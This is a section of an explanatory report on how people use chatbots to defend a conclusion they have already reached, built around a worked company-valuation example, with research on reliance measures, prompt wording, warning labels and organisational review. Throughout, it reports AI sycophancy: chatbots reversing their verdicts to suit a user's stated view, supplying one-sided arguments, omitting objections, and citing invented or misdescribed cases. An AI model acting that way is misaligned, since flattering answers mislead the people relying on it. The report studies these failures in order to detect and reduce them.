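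Another sign is that someone asks again straight after getting an answer they didn't want. People also ask again because an answer was wrong, vague or irrelevant, and *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) treats repeated prompting as a broad sign that a conversation has failed to progress. The wording of the new request helps to show the reason for it. Someone correcting a mistake usually identifies it ("You used last year's earnings"), while someone defending a figure asks for a different result ("Is there another way to look at this?").

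The reasons may also change while the conclusion stays the same. This can be innocent, since a sound conclusion often has several reasons behind it and a careful person drops the weak ones. It helps to check whether the figure changes when a reason fails. If the patents add £22 million, learning that they expire next year should lower the valuation by a good part of that. If the total stays at £90 million whichever reason fails, it didn't depend on any of them.

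Finally, she may leave bad news out of later prompts, for example by opening a new chat and giving the old earnings of £10 million. Paruchuri and colleagues point out that patients often omit details at first because they don't know which ones matter, and a newcomer to valuation might do the same. She also has a good reason to leave out the finance director's opinion if she wants an independent answer, since it might sway the chatbot. But she has no good reason to leave out the lost contract, because the chatbot can't value the company correctly without it.

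The research on wording and pushback measured how chatbots' answers changed. It didn't test whether these signs identify people with fixed views, so using them that way is a matter of judgment.

### Signs in the finished work

A polished memo gives a reader much less evidence of the pattern than the chat behind it does. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained programs to recognise from a reply alone whether a chatbot had reversed its view to suit the user. The best program averaged 70.1 on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect detection scores 100. The researchers had told the chatbots not to mention the user's preference, so the replies lacked the obvious signs, as an edited memo would. A reader therefore needs to compare the memo with something else, such as an earlier draft or the emails that preceded it.

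One possible sign is a draft that gets longer without adding facts. To check, the reader can go through the new draft and the previous one and underline every statement that somebody could look up. If the memo has grown from four pages to nine and the underlined statements are the same, the extra five pages contain only argument and explanation. That may be fine if the client is new to the field or the firm's template requires the extra length.

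Citing sources that nobody has opened is a more serious sign. The reader can ask the writer where in the source the claim appears. If a colleague checked the source, the writer may not know, but the colleague will. The court cases about invented citations show how much damage an unopened source can do, but they are better evidence of carelessness than of a conclusion chosen in advance.

The strongest objection may also be missing. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists omission as a form of sycophancy, in which a reply leaves out a relevant concern because raising it would be uncomfortable. ACC Docket's *AI Counsel*, a guide for in-house lawyers, warns that AI may write glowing market analyses of a strategy the company already prefers and play down the concerns, though this warning is based on practitioners' judgment rather than research. A memo may properly omit an objection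 if it openly argues for one side or if another document addresses the objection. The writer may also never have heard the objection, but an email from the finance director about the lost contract would rule that out.

### Signs in the organisation

The signs in an organisation are based on judgment, and the Krafton case illustrates them. One sign is that the decision was made before the analysis. An auditor can compare the date of a promise, a board minute or an announcement with the date of the first calculation. Managers often make a provisional decision and then test it, which is sensible, and they sometimes write down their reasons afterwards even though they weighed them properly at the time. The test is whether a bad result could still have stopped the plan. Chat logs can help establish the order of events, but they may be missing, as in the Krafton case, where Kim deleted his.

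The other sign is that experts stay involved only until they disagree. Suppose the tax adviser likes the analyst's first draft, the finance director questions the earnings it relies on, and only the tax adviser receives the second draft. The finance director's part of the work may have been over, but that is hard to believe if the second draft still depends on those earnings and nobody has answered him.

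### Measuring how often someone accepts wrong advice

With records of many decisions, an organisation can measure reliance instead of looking for signs of it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures for this. A person makes a decision, sees the AI's advice, and then decides again. The researchers count only the cases in which the first decision and the advice differ:

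relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice / cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = correct first decisions kept / cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Suppose a junior analyst judges whether each of 100 companies is overpriced, and she and the AI disagree about 60 of them.

| Her first decision | AI's advice | Her final decision | Cases | Name for the outcome |
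|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 30 | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 10 | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 8 | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 12 | Over-reliance |

Her relative AI reliance is 30/40, or 0.75. Her relative self-reliance is 8/20, or 0.40, so she over-relied on the AI in 60 per cent of the cases where she was right and it was wrong.

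The advice still helps her. Without it she would have been right about 20 of the 60 companies, and with it she is right about 38. But she would have been right about 40 if she had followed the AI every time. Schemmer and colleagues consider reliance on AI appropriate when the person and the AI together do better than either would alone, and she falls short of that standard. To meet it with the same 30 good switches, she would have to keep her own answer in at least 11 of the 20 cases where she was initially right.

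The two measures need to be read together, as Schemmer and colleagues' experiment illustrates. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was wrong half the time by design. Those who received no explanations switched from a wrong first answer to correct advice 29.6 per cent of the time (relative AI reliance), so they kept a wrong answer 70.4 per cent of the time. They kept a right answer against wrong advice 71.9 per cent of the time (relative self-reliance), which is almost as often. This looks more like reluctance to change an answer than good judgment, although Schemmer and colleagues took the 71.9 per cent as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. When the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict, the result was slightly better, with people keeping 69 per cent of their right answers and 61 per cent of their wrong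 ones.

Researchers don't agree on these definitions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies. Ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and ten used an older one that counts any wrong final answer matching wrong advice as overreliance, even if the person gave that answer before seeing the advice. A manager comparing overreliance rates from two studies therefore needs to know which definition each one used. Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices, so there is also little basis for saying what score is normal for a professional.

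### What the reliance measures miss

Schemmer and colleagues' measures would barely detect this pattern in the analyst with the £90 million figure. If she asks a neutral question, gets £67.5 million and keeps her own figure, the measures record under-reliance. An employer who saw only that score might encourage her to trust the chatbot more. If she then asks for arguments and the chatbot defends £90 million, its advice matches her first decision, so the measures don't count the case.

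Schemmer and colleagues reasonably left such cases out, because when a person's first decision, the advice and the final decision are all the same, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself. The older definition counts these cases as over-reliance, but it can't distinguish an analyst who happened to receive bad advice from one who requested it. These measures suit experiments in which the researchers decide what advice a person sees, but in an ordinary chat the user can keep asking until the advice changes.

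### Three checks for a fixed conclusion

In the stance-reversal test, the user asks a chatbot the same question twice, once as a believer and once as a doubter, and compares the answers. The analyst opens two new chats and tells each about the current earnings, the lost contract and the prices of similar companies. In one she adds, "I think it is worth £90 million." In the other she adds, "I think it is worth much less than £90 million." She ends both messages by asking what the company is worth. If the answers are far apart, her stated opinion is influencing them, and neither is good evidence for her figure.

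Some users have devised similar tests themselves. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed discussions on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users had pretended to be somebody else and caught the chatbot flattering them, and others had noticed that its position changed depending on how a question was framed.

Testing a chatbot with only one side of a question can make a steady preference look like flattery. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) found that a small Llama model agreed 90 per cent of the time with a user who thought books were better than films. It disagreed about as often with a user who preferred films, so it consistently favoured books. On cats versus dogs and tea versus coffee, it usually agreed with whichever side the user took.

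Jiang and colleagues ran a related test on 17 models and 600 everyday topics. They asked each model a neutral question, such as whether a habit was good or bad, 30 times and kept the topics on which it gave the same verdict at least 80 per cent of the time. Then, in a new chat, they stated the opposite preference without any argument. The share of answers that reversed the earlier verdict ranged from 5.3 per cent (Gemini 3 Flash) to 55.7 per cent (Mistral-7B, a small open model). More capable models reversed less often. Across models, the rate was 32 per cent for workplace topics and 13 per cent for health.

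Such a reversal can be reasonable, although Jiang and colleagues argue that it can only be sycophancy. Someone who says she prefers working from home has given a reason to think it would suit her. More generally, *BASIL* (2025) points out that a changed prompt may contain valid evidence, which makes a changed answer rational. The price of a company depends much less on what the analyst prefers, so the test works better on a valuation. Even then, a small shift in the answer may be reasonable, because the analyst's opinion is some evidence of value.

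The two messages should also have parallel wording. Gupta and colleagues cite research in which measured sycophancy changed substantially when the user put a view as a question instead of an assertion. The analyst should compare the reasons as well as the figures. The chatbot that Conlon and Schwardmann tested tended to raise considerations on whichever side the user leaned towards, so a chatbot could give both users the same figure but different arguments. Even if the two answers match, both may contain the same mistake.

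The stance-reversal test checks the chatbot, so a colleague needs other ways to check the analyst. One is to count how often she asks again after an unfavourable answer without adding anything new. *SCOPE* (2026) contains a usable rule for deciding whether a user has raised the same unresolved request at least three times. Rewording the request or adding urgency or personal context counts as a repeat, but a new requirement or a distinct question doesn't. *SCOPE* also counts a report that the suggested solution didn't work, but this check shouldn't, because such a report may be the new fact that justifies asking again. No research shows how many repeats are too many, so the count is best used to start a conversation with her.

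The remaining check is to ask her what evidence would change her mind. A useful answer names something specific that she could obtain, and she should give it before she knows the result. The question is worth asking because, as Nickerson noted, people seldom volunteer reasons against their own view. A manager still has to judge whether a poor answer means that her conclusion was fixed, since some people freeze when a manager asks, and nobody should have to name evidence against correct arithmetic, such as nine times £7.5 million being £67.5 million.

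### The checks applied to one conversation

Suppose the analyst opens a chat after the finance director has told her about the lost contract. The table shows her five messages in order.

| What she writes | What is new | Repeat? |
|---|---|---|
| "Earnings are now £7.5 million after a lost contract, and similar companies sell for nine times earnings. Is £90 million still right?" | A second source, with the bad news included | No |
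| "I know this sector, and £90 million feels right. Please look again." | Nothing | Yes |
| "I need a stronger reason for £90 million." | Nothing | Yes |
| "The patents expire next year. What else supports £90 million?" | A fact against her figure | Yes |
| "The customer gave four months' notice, but the contract requires six. Could it still be in force?" | A fact that could restore the earnings, and a different question | No |

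The chatbot answers her first message with £67.5 million. It cites the subscription revenue after her second message and the patents after her third, and the finance director refutes each argument. Her second, third and fourth messages are all repeat requests, each sent straight after an unfavourable answer. The fourth is honest about the patents, but it still counts as a repeat request, because a fact against her figure gives her no reason to expect better support for it.

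A colleague then runs the stance-reversal test with the facts from her first message. He asks each version several times, since one pair of answers could differ by chance. The believer's chats average £84 million and the doubter's £66 million. The £18 million gap comes from the stated opinion, so he sets the chatbot's valuations aside and returns to the sales of similar companies. If both had averaged about £67 million, he could have told her that the chatbot's first answer didn't depend on which side she took.

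He also asks what would change her mind. She says she will go down to £67.5 million if a lawyer reads the notice clause and confirms that the contract has ended. That is a good answer, unlike "a really convincing argument", which a chatbot can write for either figure. Together with her fifth message, it suggests that her view is less fixed than the three repeats implied. If the lawyer confirms this and she asks the chatbot for yet another reason, the colleague has much stronger grounds for concern.

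### When asking again is justified

Experts and chatbots are both sometimes wrong. The finance director might have subtracted a contract that the customer had already renewed, or the chatbot might have read a figure in dollars as pounds. A person who always accepted the first no would leave such mistakes uncorrected. She has a good reason to ask again if she has a new fact or can point to an error, and another person should be able to check either one. Without either, she can still take the same facts to another expert, provided she is open to hearing the same answer and doesn't disregard the first.

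Rewording a question does not by itself give a chatbot a reason to change its answer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* counts it as sycophancy when a chatbot drops a correct or well-reasoned position under pushback that contains no new information or argument. Even asking "Are you sure?" can make a model less accurate, according to research cited in *Not One Belief* (2026). If the chatbot says yes to the analyst's third wording, the answer probably reflects the wording more than the company, and the earlier refusals still count. The exception is a rewording that corrects a misunderstanding. If the chatbot had valued only the shares when she wanted the value of the whole company, she would be asking a different question.

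An expert's authority doesn't settle the matter either, especially if the expert has a stake in the answer. Dela Torre said that her lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page, and one of the lawyers she was accusing had told her the settlement was sound. That was a fair reason to ask someone else, and a court could examine her claim. After the court refused to reopen the case, she needed a new fact or an error in its ruling, not just another motion drafted by ChatGPT.

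## How users and organisations can prevent it

Users can make a chatbot's answers less slanted by asking neutral questions and leaving out their own views. This method has some of the best evidence of any safeguard a user can apply alone. Warning labels and short courses have been less effective in trials. Researchers have tested hardly any safeguards on people whom an expert has already contradicted. People who badly want a particular answer can also abandon any rule they set themselves, so some of the protection has to come from others.

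### Before asking

Before opening the chat, an analyst can spend ten minutes writing down her current estimate, what evidence would change it, and how many times she will ask the chatbot. Naming the evidence in advance makes her less committed to the estimate, and the limit discourages her from asking again when the answer goes against her.

The case for deciding first comes from research on cognitive forcing, in which an interface withholds advice until the user has made a judgment. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several such designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), before chatbots were common. People accepted wrong AI advice less often with these designs than when the advice came only with an explanation, but they rated the most effective designs worst. In an experiment described in *AI Watchdog* (2026), 373 people assessed the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, and three forcing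 techniques failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced. The techniques were least effective for people who do not much enjoy thinking hard.

Those experiments dealt with overreliance, and writing the figure down could make the problem worse for someone defending a position. In the review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people who have already committed to a view tend to respond to scrutiny by defending what they said. The analyst should therefore write the note before she gives the client a number. The most useful thing to include is what would change her mind, such as "£67.5 million if the contract has ended".

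A single yes from a chatbot means little if the user was willing to ask ten times, which is a reason to limit requests. One request for each new fact is a sensible limit, though nobody has tested it in a trial. The user can evade it by opening another chat, so it works better if a colleague has a copy of the note and can see the user's chats.

### Wording the question

Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable topics and reworded each as statements of the same claim, some beginning "I believe" or "I am convinced". They gave all 440 versions to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had two models score the replies for sycophancy. Replies to the questions showed almost no sycophancy. Scores for the other versions were 24 percentage points higher, and they rose with the certainty the user expressed.

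The researchers then had the chatbot turn each statement into a question before answering. This reduced sycophancy more than telling the chatbot not to be sycophantic. It worked best when a separate model rewrote the statement and passed on only the question.

The analyst can rewrite the prompt herself, replacing "I am convinced it is still worth £90 million" with "What is it worth?" The chatbot then has no preferred figure to support, so it is less likely to produce a new argument for one. But Dubois and colleagues tested single messages about subjects such as hobbies and health, not long disputes over money. They also used plain yes-or-no questions, so their findings may not apply to a question that assumes its answer, such as "Why is it still worth £90 million?"

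*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) compared 21 ways of attaching an opinion to a factual question. Models followed the opinion most when the user presented it as one she shared with the model ("we think"), and least when she attributed it to another AI. Professionals often write "we" to mean their firm, and a chatbot might respond to that the same way. The simplest solution is to leave the opinion out. One ChatGPT user whom Noshin and colleagues quote suggests asking for both benefits and drawbacks, so that the chatbot can't predict which answer the user wants.

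A user who can't avoid showing her view might tell the chatbot not to be sycophantic, but *SWAY* found that this helped least when the user sounded most committed, which is when she needs it. Asking the chatbot to consider the opposite assumption works better, although Claude Haiku then over-corrected on some questions by leaning against the user's view.

Users can also reduce errors by warning the chatbot that their question may contain false information. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, put invented medical details into questions and found that chatbots often elaborated on them. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation* reports that a one-line caution in the prompt cut these errors sharply. According to HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info*, GPT-4o's error rate fell from about 50 per cent to less than 25 per cent when the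 prompt warned that the information might be inaccurate. A similar line could help an analyst who isn't sure that her earnings figure is current. Giving the chatbot the right figure is much better, though, and no wording stops her from asking a slanted question afterwards.

### Asking for the opposite case

In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies of whether it deters murder, one finding that it does and one finding that it doesn't. Without guidance on how to judge the studies, people rated the one that agreed with them more highly, and their views grew stronger. Telling them to be as objective and unbiased as possible made no difference. The bias disappeared when people had to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have given the same study the same rating if its results had gone the other way.

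The analyst can open a new chat, give the chatbot the same facts and ask for the strongest case that £90 million is too high. ACC Docket similarly advises in-house lawyers to have AI play opposing counsel, or a finance chief who thinks an investment is too risky. The aim is to keep one-sided arguments from raising the analyst's confidence.

Experiments on conspiracy theories suggest that a chatbot's objections can shift even firm beliefs if they contain facts. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI. Belief fell by 0.57 standard deviations when the AI was not instructed to persuade and only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments. When people were told that the AI would try to persuade them, belief fell by 0.46, which was not detectably less. Every version tested was highly likely to keep at least half of the usual effect, except the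 one in which the AI gave no facts. An analyst might therefore learn from a chatbot she has told to argue against her. Her situation would differ from the participants', though, because they did not choose the AI's instructions and had not promised a client that the theory was true.

Using AI to challenge people's views has had mixed results in other settings. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that people assigned to play devil's advocate often do it superficially because they don't believe what they are saying. It cites an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which an AI devil's advocate could improve group decisions under the right conditions. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports that a bot increased the variety of arguments people made by 0.24 standard deviations in one experiment and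 0.11 in a second. When the bot posed as an ordinary participant, the benefit appeared only in the first. *AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making* (2026) describes a pilot with 29 people in which those who had to use AI considered more perspectives on an ethical problem, but the variety of their counterarguments hardly differed. Neither the bot experiments nor the pilot showed that people made better decisions.

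### How a devil's advocate becomes a ritual

When the person who wants £90 million also runs the chat that argues against it, she decides which facts to give the chatbot, when to stop and whether its objections are persuasive. She can then open a third chat and ask for a reply to each objection, which a chatbot will readily write. Her file now contains ten objections and ten replies, and looks like careful work. She may sincerely believe that she has tested the figure, although nothing in the exercise could have changed it.

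She also has a defensible reason to ignore the opponent, since a chatbot can argue against almost any figure as easily as for it. An objection is worth considering only if it contains something she can look up, such as the date the patents expire.

The exercise is less likely to become a formality if a colleague writes the opponent's instructions and objections stay open until someone answers them with a document or a calculation. People still need a reason to make the effort. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) reports that an AI devil's advocate made one junior group member feel less alone in disagreeing, but another said that if the outcome would be the same either way, it was better to decide without AI and save the energy.

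### Keeping the answers she did not want

An analyst should save every answer the chatbot gives, because the answers that reject her conclusion are evidence too. Without a record, she will probably remember best the answer that supported it. The record is meant to stop her confidence from rising on the last reply alone, and it lets a reviewer count how many answers supported the conclusion and how many rejected it.

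A record of chats can also be used against the user. The New York State Bar Association describes *United States v. Heppner* (2026), in which a federal court ruled that attorney-client privilege did not cover a criminal defendant's exchanges with Claude. The defendant had not been acting on his lawyer's instructions. Anyone in a dispute should therefore speak to a lawyer before typing the facts into a public chatbot. Deleting the chats later doesn't solve the problem, because people generally have to preserve evidence once they expect a lawsuit.

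### After an adverse answer

The analyst should ask again only if she has learned a new fact or can point to an error. She can hold herself to this by finishing the sentence "Since the last answer, I have learned that..." before she types anything else.

The rule fails if she counts any fresh thought as a new fact. To prevent this, she can send the supposed fact to whoever gave her the unfavourable answer before she sends it to the chatbot. The finance director already has the accounts and is more likely than the chatbot to notice that the patents have nothing to do with the lost contract.

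If the dispute continues, she needs evidence from outside the chat. Walsh reports that the researchers who studied the BCG consultants give the same advice. Links in a chatbot's reply are a start, but people seldom follow them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that in the experiment where sources reduced overreliance, participants opened one or more of them only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. The researchers had checked the quality of those links, so people who trusted them unread came to little harm, but links in an ordinary chat come without that check.

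Displaying the evidence more prominently may not be enough. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matched each claim in an answer to its supporting evidence. Its 26 participants trusted the chatbot less, by 0.44 standard deviations, but their reliance on it did not change significantly. The effort of checking may partly explain this. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less work than solving the problem. A page number and a copied passage are therefore more useful to a reviewer than a link to a 90-page filing.

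The analyst could also take the question to someone who gains nothing from the answer. She should pick that person before knowing what he thinks. Otherwise she can keep asking people until one agrees with her, as she could with a chatbot. She should also tell him that the finance director disagrees with her.

### Warnings and training

Many chatbots carry a notice that they make mistakes, meant to stop users from becoming too confident, but recent trials suggest these notices do little. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real quarrel with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong, and others saw no label.

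The banner lowered people's trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations and made them less likely to want to return to it. It did not reliably change how right they thought they were or how willing they were to make amends, though the results don't rule out a small benefit, a reduction of up to 0.19 standard deviations in how right people thought they were. A warning that only disclosed that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect on any measured outcome.

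In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 medical students ambiguous cases with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, the students saw feedback attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the other. They switched 15.3 per cent of the time without a warning and 15.9 per cent with one. These students were already reluctant to follow the chatbot, so there was little overreliance for a warning to reduce.

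Measures against overreliance can also discourage people from taking good advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) describes an experiment in which 400 people answered law school reasoning questions and estimated how many beans were in a jar, first alone and then with GPT-4o's advice. The researchers added a disclaimer to the advice, highlighted uncertain words in it, or removed the direct answer. These changes reduced overreliance but generally also made people use good advice less. The disclaimer helped people distinguish good advice from bad on the reasoning questions, but not on the bean estimates.

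Training has also had mixed results. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of instruction in using AI. Those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received correct suggestions. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have reduced the effect of the errors, but it did not eliminate it. Puppart and Aru (2025) found that a short lesson did not reduce students' overreliance on wrong ChatGPT recommendations, but *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson improved how students managed their use of a chatbot in a science task.

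A course may still teach the newcomer to check a valuation multiple of twelve before using it. But the analyst defending a £90 million valuation already knows where to find the recent sales, so she is unlikely to need more training.

### What an organisation can add

An employer can stop the person who wants a result from being the one who approves it. According to Lerner and Tetlock's review, people think more self-critically when they know, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. The audience also has to care about accuracy and about how they reached their judgment. So the firm should tell the analyst at the start that a colleague will review her work, and the colleague should not reveal his own opinion. If everyone knows that the director wants the purchase to go through, a review by the director gives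 her another reason to defend the £90 million figure.

The reviewer should estimate the value from the accounts and the finance director's email before he reads her memo, and his pay should not depend on the deal. That way, someone independent judges the value before anyone acts on her higher confidence. This arrangement follows from the research, but no trial has tested it with chatbots. It fails if the reviewer asks the same chatbot the same question, and a two-person firm may have nobody independent to ask.

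The firm can also require writers to attach the passage they relied on from each source. A policy alone may achieve little. The New York State Bar Association describes a Mississippi case, *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*, in which three lawyers filed a memo with invented citations after attending a course on the ethics of AI. Their firm then restricted AI to a single program, but a junior lawyer broke the rule, and at least ten filings she drafted contained false material. A reviewer who asks for the copied passage would catch an invented case much sooner, because the writer would have no judgment to copy from.

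Recording adverse advice makes it harder to leave out. The memo can include a section recording who disagreed, why, and which fact answered the objection, and the dissenter can confirm that it represents him fairly. Maria Park's written warnings at Krafton survived and later helped the court, but they did not stop the dismissals. Keeping a record also gives people a reason to voice their doubts by telephone instead of in writing, so the reviewer should speak directly to the finance director.

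Walsh passes on a suggestion to use "judge agents", separate AI systems that critique a chatbot's output and raise counterpoints. They could examine far more memos than a human reviewer, but they may make the same mistakes as the chatbot, and the analyst can ignore their criticism if she is the only person who reads it.

### What professional rules and the law require

In July 2024, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 applied lawyers' existing duties to AI, including competence, confidentiality, communication with clients and reasonable fees, according to ACC Docket. Lawyers don't have to be AI experts, but they must reasonably understand what the specific tool they use can and can't do. Georgetown Law notes that the opinion doesn't apply to people who represent themselves, as Dela Torre did. Courts can still penalise them, and a Missouri court ordered one to pay $10,000 over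 invented case law in a frivolous appeal.

Part 161, the New York courts' rule on AI, took effect on 1 June 2026. According to the New York State Bar Association, it allows lawyers to prepare papers with AI and does not require them to disclose it. Part 161 also offers judges a model rule that requires lawyers to review each paper carefully and independently make sure it contains no fabricated material. Judges may adopt the model rule, write their own or add nothing.

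Courts can penalise the client as well as the lawyer. In *Flycatcher Corp. v. Affable Avenue*, a defence lawyer filed false citations, then filed more when the court asked him to explain them. The federal court struck out the papers and entered judgment against his client. In a family's dispute over an Oregon winery, the lawyers on one side had to pay $95,000 towards their opponents' fees, apparently the largest such award by June 2026. One of them had to pay a further $15,500.

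These rules do little to prevent bad arguments that cite real sources. In *Lexos Media v. Overstock*, someone asked ChatGPT to play a judge and write an order denying a motion, with case law to support that result. ChatGPT cited a real case for favourable statements that were false, which a lawyer could have discovered by reading the case. If the statements had been accurate but ten better cases had pointed the other way, checking the citation would not have revealed the problem.

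Other duties cover part of that gap. Lawyers may not bring frivolous claims, and half of the penalty in LeTennier's appeal was for breaking that rule rather than for invented cases. They must also tell the court about a binding decision directly against their client if the other side has missed it, and give their client candid advice. But an argument can be weak without being frivolous, and none of these duties applies to an analyst's valuation.

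Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output. High-risk uses include tools for deciding whom to hire or dismiss, but not ordinary company valuations, and the duty does not yet apply. The trials of warning labels also give reason to doubt that awareness alone will change many decisions. The analyst who rejects £67.5 million and asks again has a different problem, because they are not deferring to the chatbot.

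### One valuation from first question to decision

Suppose the finance director reports the lost contract on Monday morning, a month after the analyst gave the client a figure of £90 million. The analyst writes in her note that she will cut the figure if the contract has ended for good, and that she will ask the chatbot one question about each new fact. She sends the note to a colleague who earns nothing from the deal.

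In a fresh chat, she gives the current earnings, the lost contract and the prices from eight recent sales, without mentioning her own figure. The chatbot suggests £65 million to £70 million. Her colleague then writes instructions for a second chat, which makes the case that £90 million is too high. It raises two objections:

- The next-largest customer might also leave. She opens that contract, finds that it runs for another three years and drops the objection.
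- One of the eight sales included a building. The accounts confirm it, and leaving that sale out lowers the average multiple from 9 to 8.8.

While reading the lost contract, she notices that the customer gave four months' notice instead of six. This is a new fact, so she asks the chatbot about it. It replies that the contract may have renewed automatically. She sends the clause to the finance director and the firm's lawyer instead of asking for more arguments. On Tuesday the lawyer finds another clause that let the customer leave on three months' notice after a price rise. The company had raised its prices in January, so the contract has ended.

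Her colleague, working only from the source documents, values the company at £65 million before he reads her memo. She multiplies £7.5 million by 8.8 and tells the client that the company is worth £66 million. If the lawyer had found the contract still in force, the same procedure would have supported a valuation of £88 million.

| Task | Who does it | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the note | Analyst | 10 |
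| Asking the neutral question | Analyst | 10 |
| Getting the opposing case and checking the customer's contract | Analyst | 40 |
| Opening the accounts for eight sales | Analyst | 60 |
| Asking about the notice clause and briefing the lawyer | Analyst | 15 |
| Reading the lost contract | Lawyer | 60 |
| Making an independent estimate and reviewing the memo | Colleague | 45 |

The work takes four hours, spread over two days. At £150 an hour each for the analyst and her colleague and £350 for the lawyer, it costs £800. Asking a chatbot for three more arguments would have taken the analyst about fifteen minutes.

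The client would have overpaid by £24 million at the old price, so the £800 procedure is worth paying for if it has at least a 1 in 30,000 chance of preventing that. For a decision with £5,000 at stake, it would need a 16 per cent chance. For a decision that small, using only the note and the neutral question makes more sense, because they take twenty minutes and cost £50.

The analyst's firm pays the £800 and may lose its fee if the seller refuses £66 million, while the client gets the benefit. When hiring the firm, a client who wants this protection should require the adverse advice and the reviewer's own estimate along with the valuation.
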